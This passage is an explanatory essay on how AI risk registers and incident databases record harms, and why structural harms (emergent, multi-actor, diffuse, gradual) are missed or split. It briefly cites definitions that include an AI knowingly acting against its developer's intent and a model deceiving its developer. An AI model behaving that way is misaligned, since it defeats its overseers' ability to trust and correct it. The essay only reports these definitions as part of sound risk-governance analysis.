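# What AI risk registers miss about structural harms

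## Risk registers and structural harms

A risk register is an organisation's list of what might go wrong for it, with one risk per row. Banks, hospitals, builders and government departments keep these private registers, as do companies that make or use artificial intelligence (AI). Public lists now exist too. Researchers compile repositories of AI risks from the literature, governments and standards bodies publish lists of risks, and incident databases record cases in which an AI system contributed to harm.

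All risk registers divide their subject into separate entries. This works well for a lost laptop, but it may work badly for a harm that many companies produce together without any of them doing much wrong, or for one that affects each of a million people so little that nobody complains. If so, readers who treat a register as a complete account of the danger will give too much weight to single events with someone to blame. Whether AI risk registers have this bias, and how large it is, are empirical questions, but to answer them we first need to be clear about what a register contains and what makes a harm "structural".

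### What a register contains

The international standards body ISO defines a risk register only as a "record of information about identified risks". *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes that definition and provides a template with twelve fields. It also includes invented rows, one of them about someone leaving a workstation in a taxi.

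| Field | What goes in it | The lost workstation |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A running number | 5 |
| Priority | Rank against the other entries | 2 |
| Description | A short scenario: threat, asset, method, impact | Loss of a portable workstation that holds digital designs |
| Category | A theme under which staff can group entries | System and communications protection |
| Likelihood | Estimated chance of the scenario before any response | 0.8 |
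| Impact | Size of the consequences without further response | 0.7 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 56%, moderate |
| Response type | For a threat: accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $275,000 |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Encrypt disks, track devices remotely, back up designs |
| Owner | The party accountable for the risk | A named employee |
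| Status | Where things stand | Updated |

The row suits a missing laptop because the risk involves one object, one moment of loss and one person responsible. The response also doesn't depend on what anyone else does, since an encrypted disk protects the designs even if every competitor leaves its own laptops unlocked.

Other subjects fit less well. NIST defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives in question are the organisation's own. Its sample register for a whole enterprise scores impact under finance, reputation and mission, so a harm to outsiders shows up there mainly to the extent that it costs money, embarrasses the organisation or gets in the way of its work. (NIST's definition of *cybersecurity* risk does also mention individuals, other organisations and the nation, so nothing forbids a wider view.)

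None of the twelve fields links one row to another. Organisations may add fields, and NIST suggests keeping a longer "risk detail record" behind each row, with assumptions and underlying threats. But staff pass on the rows, not these records, when they merge the registers of single systems into one for each organisation and then into one for the enterprise, standardising and ranking the entries as they go. NIST warns that enterprises commonly treat a complex system as a single source of risk and fail to understand how the risks inside it connect.

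### The AI lists

Most of the well-known AI risk lists are not registers in this sense. A risk repository gathers risks from many publications, usually without scores or owners, because it doesn't belong to an organisation that could act on it. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted by both cause and domain of harm. IBM's AI Risk Atlas is a smaller list for companies that use AI. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), it groups risks by origin into training data, inference (running a trained model), output, non-technical and agentic risks.

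An incident database records past events. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Its handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), describes a record with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the system involved, its developer, its deployer and whoever was harmed. The record doesn't include a likelihood, because the incident has already happened, or an owner. The deployer field identifies who ran the system, not who has to fix the problem. The AIID also keeps a separate type of record, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected.

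The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds incidents and hazards in clusters of news articles about the same event, using a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. By late February 2026 it listed about 13,664 incidents and hazards. AIAAIC, an independent public-interest repository, covers controversies as well as incidents. On its submission form, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in cases where a system's opacity contributed to a backlash.

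Public bodies publish official risk lists so that others can plan for the risks on them. National risk registers, such as the United Kingdom's, rate the emergencies a country could face by likelihood and impact. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for managing them, but it does not rate the risks in this way.

### Accident, misuse and structure

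The word "structural" entered the discussion of AI risk as a criticism of how analysts classified risks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts tended to divide AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically (such as making a fake video for a phishing campaign), and accidents, where the system behaves in a way nobody intended (such as a self-driving car misreading the road). Both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, and so to the person or machine closest to the harm.

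Their counter-example is the role of European railways in the origins of the First World War. On one prominent reading, the railways helped to bring about the war because their interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways were dangerous because they narrowed governments' choices, even though nobody misused a train and the trains ran as intended.

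Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the distinction with a counterfactual. Someone thinking about misuse asks what would have happened if one malicious person had lacked the motive or the means, and someone thinking about accidents asks what would have happened if one engineer had been more careful. Someone taking a structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

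AI and the structure around it affect each other. If better data processing lets one state track another's hidden missiles, both have more reason to strike early in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve an AI system. The structure can also change what people do with AI, as it did before an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

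*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) develops this into a classification. Kilian defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider system of people, institutions and technology. The definition includes chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Some structural risks begin with an existing structure, for example when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it properly. Others begin with the AI system, for example when recommendation algorithms gradually change what their users want to see. Kilian lists feedback loops separately. In one such loop, companies race each other, governments pay for more AI because their rivals do, and the money speeds up the companies' race.

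The scheme is useful as a map of causes, though it is a poor sorting device. Kilian concedes that putting a case under one heading or another is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings anyway. The evidence for the examples is also uneven. For the claim that social media algorithms swayed the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election, Kilian leans a good deal on the fact that people widely believe it. (That is partly a weakness of the paper and partly a feature of the subject. Harms of this shape are hard to pin to a cause, which is one reason to expect trouble when somebody tries to enter them in a list.)

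In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, Sam Clarke (2022) argues that "structural" is primarily a perspective on risk rather than a kind of risk. One can look for structural causes behind any risk, including an ordinary accident, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke allows that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes matter especially, as long as they admit that its boundaries are vague. In a later comment, Clarke was less enthusiastic about the terminology, writing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and that sorting cases by which one "mostly" applies adds little.

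Other writers do treat structural risk as a category. Google DeepMind's technical safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes. It defines them as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, aligning one model better or tightening one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm. The plan then concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that structural risks often need individually tailored approaches, and new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. That is reasonable for one company, but it shows that a category can be named and defined and still get little of the work. Kilian's paper treats structural risks both ways, calling them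 a "distinct category" early on and later allowing that a perspective frames them more clearly.

Calling a harm structural may also obscure who is to blame. In a discussion under David Krueger's 2023 post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. In the Uber case, career pressure explains why the engineers switched off the brake, but it doesn't remove their responsibility for doing so.

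The two views have different consequences for a list. The Uber crash already fits in an incident database, but its entry needs room to describe the pressure on the engineers. A missile crisis that AI makes more likely, with no AI used in the fighting, may have no entry at all. It therefore seems best to call a harm structural only when it comes from the way many actors, systems and incentives fit together, so that no single faulty system or wrongdoer accounts for it. Other harms can still have structural causes.

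### Four properties

Writers who talk about structural harm tend to run four properties together, and they come apart. A constructed case helps to separate them.

If two hundred employers screen applicants with the same vendor's hiring model, each might check its own results and find a modest error rate. The model rejects some people who could have done the job, as any screening method does. But it tends to score a person the same way wherever they apply, so it often rejects the same qualified people at one employer after another, and some of them at every employer that uses it. No employer notices this, because each sees only its own applicants.

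This harm is *emergent*, meaning that it arises from interaction and nobody will find it by examining one part alone. An audit of the model would reveal its error rate but not how many employers use it. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes the same property in complex systems, where connected and adapting members produce behaviour that is hard to deduce from the starting conditions. Safety engineers have an older picture, the "Swiss cheese model", in which an accident happens only when the holes in several layers of defence line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, objects that this picture treats failure as random when risk depends on how the system is put together. In the hiring case, the holes mostly line up because the employers use the same model.

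The harm is also *multi-actor*, meaning that several parties contribute to it and none causes it alone. If one employer drops the model, a rejected applicant gains one more chance but is still rejected by the other 199. The vendor could improve the model so that it wrongly rejects fewer people. Those it still wrongly rejected would be turned away by every employer using it, and that part of the harm comes from sharing the model. Multi-actor harm need not be emergent, though. Several people's decisions contributed to the Uber crash, but an inspector with access to that one car could have found the disabled brake.

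A harm is *diffuse* when it is spread so thinly over people or time that no single case stands out. The hiring harm fits this definition when each rejection is considered separately, since each is unremarkable. But some people are rejected repeatedly, and for them the combined harm is substantial. A clearer example of diffuse harm would be a phone company whose billing software overcharges ten million customers by a few pence a month. In that case, one company is responsible, and an auditor could quickly find the overcharge.

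A *gradual* harm builds up without happening at any one moment. The hiring harm would be gradual if the employers adopted the model one after another over ten years, and sudden if an industry body imposed it on all of them on the same day. Many gradual harms are not structural, such as when a hospital's diagnostic model loses accuracy as the hospital's patients change.

The reason to keep the four apart is that lists may cope with some of them much better than others. When the AI Incident Database explains what an incident is, one of its examples is a stock market "flash crash" in which billions of dollars change hands. Flash crashes are usually put down to automated traders reacting to one another, so the harm is emergent and multi-actor. It gets in all the same, presumably because it is sudden and hard to overlook. (The example does, however, attribute the crash to "a trading algorithm",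 in the singular.)

### Three ways to miss a harm

The complaint that a list "misses" structural harm can mean three different things. The harm may have no entry. It may have too little coverage, such as one vague line for an enormous subject or a handful of records for a great many cases. Or it may be described, even well, but not linked to other entries, so readers cannot tell that one risk makes another worse or that several risks share a cause.

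The MIT repository shows why it helps to specify whether structural harms are missing from a register, thinly covered, or listed without their links to other risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives competitive dynamics, concentration of power and multi-agent risks a subdomain each, so structural harms are not missing from the repository. It is fairer to say that some of the literature behind it covers them thinly. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed, though over 75% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm in some form. They also state that they could not capture interactions between risks, or the likelihood or severity of those risks.

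Linking register entries does not always capture structural harms. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) presents IBM's tools for its atlas as a way to connect scattered risk lists, including MIT's repository and NIST's framework. Such mappings help a company find the same risk under another list's name, but they do not record the causal links that make up a structural harm, such as a race between developers making careless testing more likely.

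In the hiring case, all three can occur at once. An employer's register may well have a row for "screening tool rejects qualified applicants" but none for people whom every employer rejects. An incident database may hold a record or two about applicant scoring. Of the incidents added from May to July, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed only five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, including applicant scoring. Two hundred registers could each have an accurate row about the same model, but no field to record that the model also appears in the other 199.

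## Which harms are admitted to the lists

Before anyone can split, sort or score an entry, somebody has to decide whether it belongs on the list. The AI Incident Database explains this decision in unusual detail. In version 2 of their editors' guide, dated October 2026, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to put five questions to every report that comes in:

1. Is there a specific event? A traceable series of occurrences will do, but a general risk, trend or criticism will not.
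2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may remain unknown.
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did somebody or something suffer harm, or come close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Parts of this test are broad enough to include structural harms. The guide's definition of an "AI system" can include human operators and an organisation's workflows as well as a model, and the victim can be an institution or a social system. Structural harms are more likely to fail the test on causation or because it requires a specific event.

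### The but-for test

Editors judge causation by asking whether the specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. A harm passes this test if the answer is no, as it clearly is for the Uber crash. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

The but-for test works less well when the causes are redundant. Suppose five video platforms recommend the same dangerous diet to the same teenagers. If any one platform switched off its algorithm, the teenagers would still see the diet on the other four, so each algorithm fails the test when an editor considers it alone. Lawyers have the same trouble when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Harms that are structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, where changing one agent's behaviour makes little difference,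 fail the test more or less by definition when it is applied to one agent's system.

Editors can avoid this problem by asking the but-for question about all five algorithms together. A record may name several implicated systems, and Atherton and McGregor describe that question only as "usually sufficient". But somebody would first have to publish a report that treats the five platforms as parts of one event.

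### Incidents and issues

The preference for events dates from the start of the AI Incident Database. According to the project's own short history, its early collectors left out search results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. By 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports that didn't qualify as incidents but still seemed worth keeping. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second type of record, the "issue", to hold them. The idea came from computer security, where a known weakness in web-server software gets its own record whether or not anyone's data has leaked.

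In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues called their definition of an incident "eventy" and gave three examples of reports it ruled out. One said that China had developed an AI "prosecutor", but the harm the team expected from it had not happened yet. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships without describing a specific case. The third covered research in which small changes to street signs fooled a machine-learning system, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

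All three concern harm that might happen later. A harder case in the same backlog concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, and McGregor and colleagues explain that the editors were holding them back until a Palestinian was known to have been misidentified. The editors could instead have treated the system's existence as an interference with Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But Palestinians might also argue that the human operators would go on harming them at the checkpoint even if the cameras were removed, and the candidate incident could then fail the but-for test. The case for a record about the AI therefore weakens as more of the harm comes from the checkpoint as a whole. Classifying the reports as an issue at least kept them in the database.

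The 2026 guide applies the same split to statistics. Atherton and McGregor's presumptive exclusions include "aggregate claims that cannot be resolved into identifiable events", unless the claims themselves describe a bounded episode. An aggregate study that finds a pattern but identifies no event-level cases becomes an issue. For recurring complaints about pricing, ranking, surveillance or discrimination, editors look for a bounded deployment with transactions or decisions that someone can trace. If a source has only a statistical disparity, it stays an issue until somebody can identify the incidents behind it. Nor does scale make up for a lack of serious consequences: thousands of people reporting that a chatbot is down do not make an incident. (All of these rules are defaults, and editors may depart from them when the evidence calls for it.)

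As a result, the "issue" category holds two different kinds of evidence. Under these rules, a trick with a street sign that nobody has used is an issue, and so is a careful study showing that a benefits algorithm wrongly flagged several thousand families, if the study doesn't identify the families or the decisions. But the harm in the study has already happened and a researcher has detected it, which doesn't fit well with the definition of an issue as harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

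There is a decent argument for keeping such studies apart from incidents, because a disparity can have an innocent explanation and a database of events needs something an investigator can check. The argument is weaker for putting them with hypothetical attacks. People can still find the study by searching both collections, but they will miss it if they count only incidents, however many people it covers.

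### Harm to society as a whole

The editors have also said that they index harms to society. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss harms that emerge across thousands of people and are perhaps impossible to observe in any one of them. They say the database takes "this broader perspective" and includes such cases, although these are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others. Atherton and McGregor both worked on that paper, so the strict rules of 2026 come from people who had already considered the problem.

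In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation algorithm reportedly showed more election-fraud content to the users who already doubted the election most. Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm. The argument for including the incident is that polarised political discourse is itself a harm to society.

Incident 101 is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could identify many victims, and the scandal brought down the government. But they couldn't say when the incident began, because it was unclear when officials had introduced the faulty components. The end date was also unclear, since some of the families' children had gone into foster care. The editors still listed the incident, so a missing start date doesn't keep out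 a gradual harm when its victims are easy to find.

Version 2 of the guide also widens the list of things that an incident can harm. Editors can now tag privacy, environmental quality, epistemic integrity (people's ability to know and verify things) and information integrity. This partly makes room for structural harm, because an editor can record damage to public knowledge without finding a person who was deceived. But the tags apply only once an incident has qualified, and epistemic integrity covers the ability of a "bounded audience, institution, or process" to work from reliable information. That includes a fake video that misleads one town before a vote, but not a slow decline in people's trust in video, which has no bounded audience or date. Atherton and McGregor say of political synthetic media that a diffuse, recurring concern without a qualifying event may be better treated as an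 issue.

The 2024 statement and the 2026 guide are therefore barely compatible. The database accepts harm to society when it occurs in a bounded episode, such as a campaign, a deployment or an election. The YouTube case might not qualify today if the only evidence were a study of what the algorithm recommended to different groups.

### How other definitions compare

Other bodies use different criteria for inclusion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) collects the main definitions from databases and laws. The following is a rough comparison of their wording with the four properties.

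| Definition | Key wording | What it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | "harm or near harm event" | Diffuse or gradual harm that nobody can trace to cases or a bounded episode |
| AIAAIC, "incident" | "sudden"; "becomes public" | Gradual harm, and diffuse harm that attracts no attention |
| OECD, "incident" | "event, circumstance or series of events"; "one or more AI systems" | None of the four |
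| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | "an AI system"; "serious harm" | Most diffuse harm, and emergent or multi-actor harm that nobody can trace to one system |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | "death or bodily injury"; "catastrophic risk" | Diffuse and gradual harm, and most emergent or multi-actor harm |

AIAAIC's definition of an incident is the clearest example of wording that could exclude gradual harms. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes it as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger')" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. If AIAAIC's editors applied that literally, a hospital model that lost accuracy over five years would not count until a sudden event exposed the decline. However, the repository also collects controversies, so it isn't limited to sudden events.

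The OECD's definition is the widest, and a harm with all four properties could still meet it. The definition covers a "circumstance", which need not happen at any particular moment, and "one or more AI systems", which allows for harm from their interaction. The systems may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", and the listed harms include harm to communities.

Its monitor collects much less than this. According to the OECD, a language model sorts the monitor's clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Each day's run covers events from the previous one to four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. Out of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, around ten become incidents or hazards (the same page elsewhere gives an average of thirty). The monitor can record a gradual harm, but only if it makes the news, for example when a court rules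 on it or a university publishes a study. The monitor then records that week's news, though the harm may have been building for years.

Event Registry, the service that supplies the news, also uses a narrower definition. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the company takes an AI incident or hazard to be an "unexpected or unintended event". The railways of 1914 would not have counted, since the trains did what their planners intended. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because the monitor classifies events using the OECD's own definitions.

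The two laws are narrower because they impose duties. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Slightly worse sleep would not meet the health threshold, even if it affected a million people. The clause on fundamental rights is broader because it doesn't include the word "serious", so it could cover a system that discriminated slightly against a great many people.

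Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act sets reporting deadlines of two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm. A provider can meet a deadline only if it has noticed the incident. Sidhu and colleagues also observe that providers and deployers may both be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

California's law, SB 53, goes furthest in the other direction. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident: death or injury from stolen model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last requires no harm. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or property damage "arising from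 a single incident", so ten thousand deaths spread across many hospitals over a decade would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

The narrow wording makes sense for a reporting duty, because a company that faces penalties for failing to report needs to be able to recognise what it must report. A duty to report its share in the decline of public trust would be close to unenforceable. The wording becomes a problem when people use the resulting reports as a general picture of AI harm.

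Companies can set similar conditions for the risks they plan for. Meta's framework for its most advanced models, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible to bring about in the same way with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". To count as plausible, a risk must have an identifiable causal pathway and at least one threat scenario that the company can simulate. A slow harm can qualify only if nobody could remedy it, so the criteria exclude harm that builds up slowly and that people could still reverse, which is arguably where early attention would do the most good. The assessors gave Meta only 10% for justifying its exclusions because it didn't explain why it had left out persuasion and loss of control, among other risks.

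### The MIT repository's filter

The MIT repository collects possible harms, so it doesn't need an event test. But Slattery and colleagues, who compiled it, had to choose which documents to take risks from, and their criteria have a somewhat similar effect. They assessed 91 documents in full during their original search and kept 43 (later additions brought the total to 74). They excluded documents that discussed the impacts or consequences of AI without specifying particular risks, documents about how to assess risk, and documents about sources of risk at a high level of abstraction (their example is "the sources of sociotechnical risk").

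Slattery and colleagues had practical reasons for their exclusions. They left out papers on broad consequences because these don't contain risks that a reader can extract and classify. They left out papers that only discussed other people's frameworks because they wanted each risk in its original wording. They also excluded papers on a single sector, place or category of risk because they aimed to compile broad classifications. They report that they added two of these criteria after registering their plan for the review in April 2024, to keep only the most relevant documents. One excludes papers on a single category of risk, and the other excludes papers on sources of risk and assessment processes.

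These rules are sensible for building a catalogue, but they make it hard to include the kind of writing in which people work out structural harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay argues for a way of looking at risk rather than listing risks, so an essay like it would be unlikely to qualify. A whole paper on how competition between AI developers erodes safety testing might be excluded for covering a single category, while a framework with two sentences on the subject could qualify.

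Still, this filter is weaker than the AI Incident Database's. It applies to documents, so any structural risk can enter if an eligible framework names it. Competitive dynamics got a subdomain this way. Some risks entered the database but were described too broadly to code in its causal classification. Slattery and colleagues mention "damage to political and economic institutions" as an example.

Other reviewers have filtered for large-scale risks instead. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists the documents that its compilers rejected, several of them because they "did not discuss large-scale risks", including a study of negative emotions that generative AI provokes. The makers of a list can therefore choose to favour large, systemic harms, since list-making doesn't require them to begin with specific ones.

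### A crash and a lawsuit

The flash crash is a good test of whether events crowd out structural harms. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US regulators traced the crash to a very large automated sell order and to how other automated traders reacted to it and to one another. An editor would still have little trouble with the five questions, because the crash has a date, a market, a set of trading algorithms, a loss, and plenty of evidence. The but-for question is also easy to answer if it is asked about the algorithms together. This helps to explain why the AI Incident Database can use a flash crash as an example of an incident.

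Suppose that the same traders, reacting to one another in the same way, had instead added a tiny cost to every share purchase for ten years. The harm would be just as emergent, with just as many contributors, and the total could be larger. But it would not have happened on any particular day, and no investor would have noticed it. An economist might estimate the cost, but the estimate would be an aggregate study, so editors would list it as an issue if anyone submitted it. The two cases differ only in how the harm is spread over time and people, which suggests that the event test mainly excludes gradual and diffuse harm. Emergent and multi-actor harms can pass it when they happen quickly and visibly, although the but-for test may still exclude them if an editor considers one system at a time.

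A lawsuit can present a diffuse pattern as a single event. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He said that he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through its system and been rejected every time, and he alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could be invited to join. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates.

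Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a class action may reveal an ongoing incident, which the editor should date from the earliest documented harm where possible and otherwise from the filing date. A complaint like Mobley's provides most of what the five questions require: a named person, a system, a series of decisions and a public document. Because the database records allegations, the editor doesn't have to wait for a verdict. So one man's unproven complaint can become an incident, while a study of a million applications that finds the same disparity without identifying cases remains an issue. The complaint isn't necessarily better evidence that the software is at fault, but it describes what happened to a particular person.

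This route has two drawbacks. Somebody has to suspect the software and have the time and money to sue. The harm also has to resemble a legal wrong by an identifiable defendant, as age discrimination does. Many structural harms have no obvious defendant, and the law may not treat them as wrongs.

### The hiring example

The two hundred employers who share a vendor's hiring model are in a similar position to Workday's customers, except that the example involves no discrimination by age, race or disability. That rules out the most likely lawsuit, and the EU's clause on fundamental rights probably doesn't apply either.

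Whether the case passes the AI Incident Database's test depends on how the report describes it. A report of one rejection by one employer probably fails. The harm is slight and might well have happened anyway, since any other screening method would also turn away some good candidates. A report that follows one applicant through sixty rejections and shows that the same model was behind them all should qualify as an incident. It has a traceable series of decisions, an identifiable victim and a serious consequence. It also passes the but-for test, because with sixty different screening methods the applicant would still have lost some of the jobs, but probably not all of them. If researchers show that the model shuts out about 2% of qualified applicants across the industry but can't say who they are, the finding counts as an issue.

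To identify the version of this harm that qualifies, someone has to compare rejections across employers. The applicant probably doesn't know that the employers use the same model, and no employer knows about the others' rejections. The vendor may have the data that would connect the rejections, but publishing it would invite the kind of claim that Workday has had to defend against.

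## How entries are split, merged and counted

When editors accept a report about the shared hiring model, they must decide whether to open a new entry or add the report to an existing one. The compilers of a risk repository face a similar decision whenever two papers describe what may be the same risk. The decision depends on the list's granularity (how finely it divides its subject) and its deduplication rule (when two items count as the same and should share an entry). These choices determine how many entries a harm gets, and readers can easily mistake that number for a measure of how much the harm matters.

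### What counts as one entry

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) applied the strictest rule against duplicates in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected risks from "model cards", the documents in which developers describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and merged the ones that repeated each other. The MIT team, by contrast, kept the repeats.

| List | What one entry is | What happens to repeats |
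|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | A category or subcategory of risk in one source document | They stay, once for each document |
| AI Incident Database | An event or a traceable episode | New reports join the existing incident; similar events may become "variants" |
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles | Software finds similar entries and a language model decides whether to group them |
| AI Model Risk Catalog | A distinct risk that developers mention | Software and then people merge them, keeping the fuller version |
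| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | A risk, filed by where it originates | Other lists' versions stay separate, with mappings between them |
| NIST's generative AI profile | One of twelve broad risks | Related concerns share an entry from the start |

The entries vary widely in scope. One of NIST's twelve covers both harmful bias and homogenisation, so unfair treatment of a group shares an entry with the different problem of outputs that are all alike. IBM divides risks more finely, by the stage at which they arise. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which sets out a rival scheme for auditors, notes that IBM's arrangement suits development teams but is harder to match with regulation, because regulators organise by type of harm. Discrimination in hiring, for example, could appear in IBM's scheme once as a problem with the training data and again as a problem with the output.

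Even a single list can be counted in more than one way. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, the Eticas taxonomy has 10 high-level risks, 21 sub-groups and 70 sub-categories, so 10, 21 and 70 are all correct counts of its risks.

*Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 conference poster that compares incident databases, shows that an AIAAIC record can list several countries, sectors and operators but gives only a year for the date. One record can therefore cover a harm that many operators contributed to, but its date field can't show how long the harm lasted.

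### When editors decide

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document and an incident is the event it describes. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach later articles, lawsuits, recalls and official findings to the original incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing record. By January 2025 the database had 4,406 reports on 869 incidents, or about five per incident.

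Incidents and reports are easy to confuse. In the 2025 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues wrote that the database "now includes over 3,000 real-world instances" in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. That appears to be the number of reports. Paeth and colleagues, who work on the database, had put the totals at over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so counting reports as instances makes the record of harm look about four times as large as it was.

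A harder problem arises when one system fails many people in much the same way. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues asked whether each misidentification by facial recognition at checkpoints should become an incident if every one were reported. Each new incident takes an editor's time and adds work for the people who later classify it, and a popular language model could produce thousands. McGregor and colleagues proposed the "variant", a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. A variant's number follows that of the original incident, so the third variant of Incident 101 would be 101.3.

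The 2026 guide keeps those three conditions but lets editors open a separate incident if recording an event as a variant would obscure differences in actors, places or official responses. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, editors should usually link the two as "related incidents" instead. This is sensible because a wrong guess about a shared cause would mislead people who use the record. It also means that editors usually can't treat two harms as variants until somebody has identified the system behind both.

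Under a separate rule, editors may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if their source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They may also give part of the campaign its own incident if researchers would have reason to look for it separately. The database already had entries at both levels in 2024. One covered Russia's use of AI in disinformation meant to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another covered a deepfake targeting Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create an entry for every post, image or target.

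Recording both levels preserves the overall pattern as well as the individual case, as a record of structural harm should, although anyone adding up the entries may count some harm twice. But the rule is for coordinated campaigns. Two hundred employers who happen to buy the same hiring model have no common plan, so it is less clear that the rule would cover them, even if their combined effect on applicants were worse than that of many campaigns.

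### When software decides

When a new incident or hazard reaches the OECD's monitor, software converts its summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The software then finds the ten existing summaries with the closest embeddings. A language model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them, and if not, the event becomes a new entry.

The monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days, so a scandal that leads to a lawsuit, a ruling and an appeal over three years could have four entries there, unless the similarity check catches them, and one in the AI Incident Database. The monitor's count would then partly reflect how often the story returned to the news.

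The AI Model Risk Catalog shows how much work a thorough merger takes. Rao and colleagues began with 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because developers had left the default template in place. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which Rao and colleagues reduced to 2,863 entries.

Copying accounts for most of the reduction. Some 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, and Rao and colleagues kept only the most downloaded card from each set of copies, leaving 2,672. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks from these cards, then removed exact repeats and looked for near-repeats. A pair of risks counted as duplicates if it passed two tests:

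- a score of at least 75 for similarity of wording;
- a cosine similarity above 0.85 between the embeddings, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

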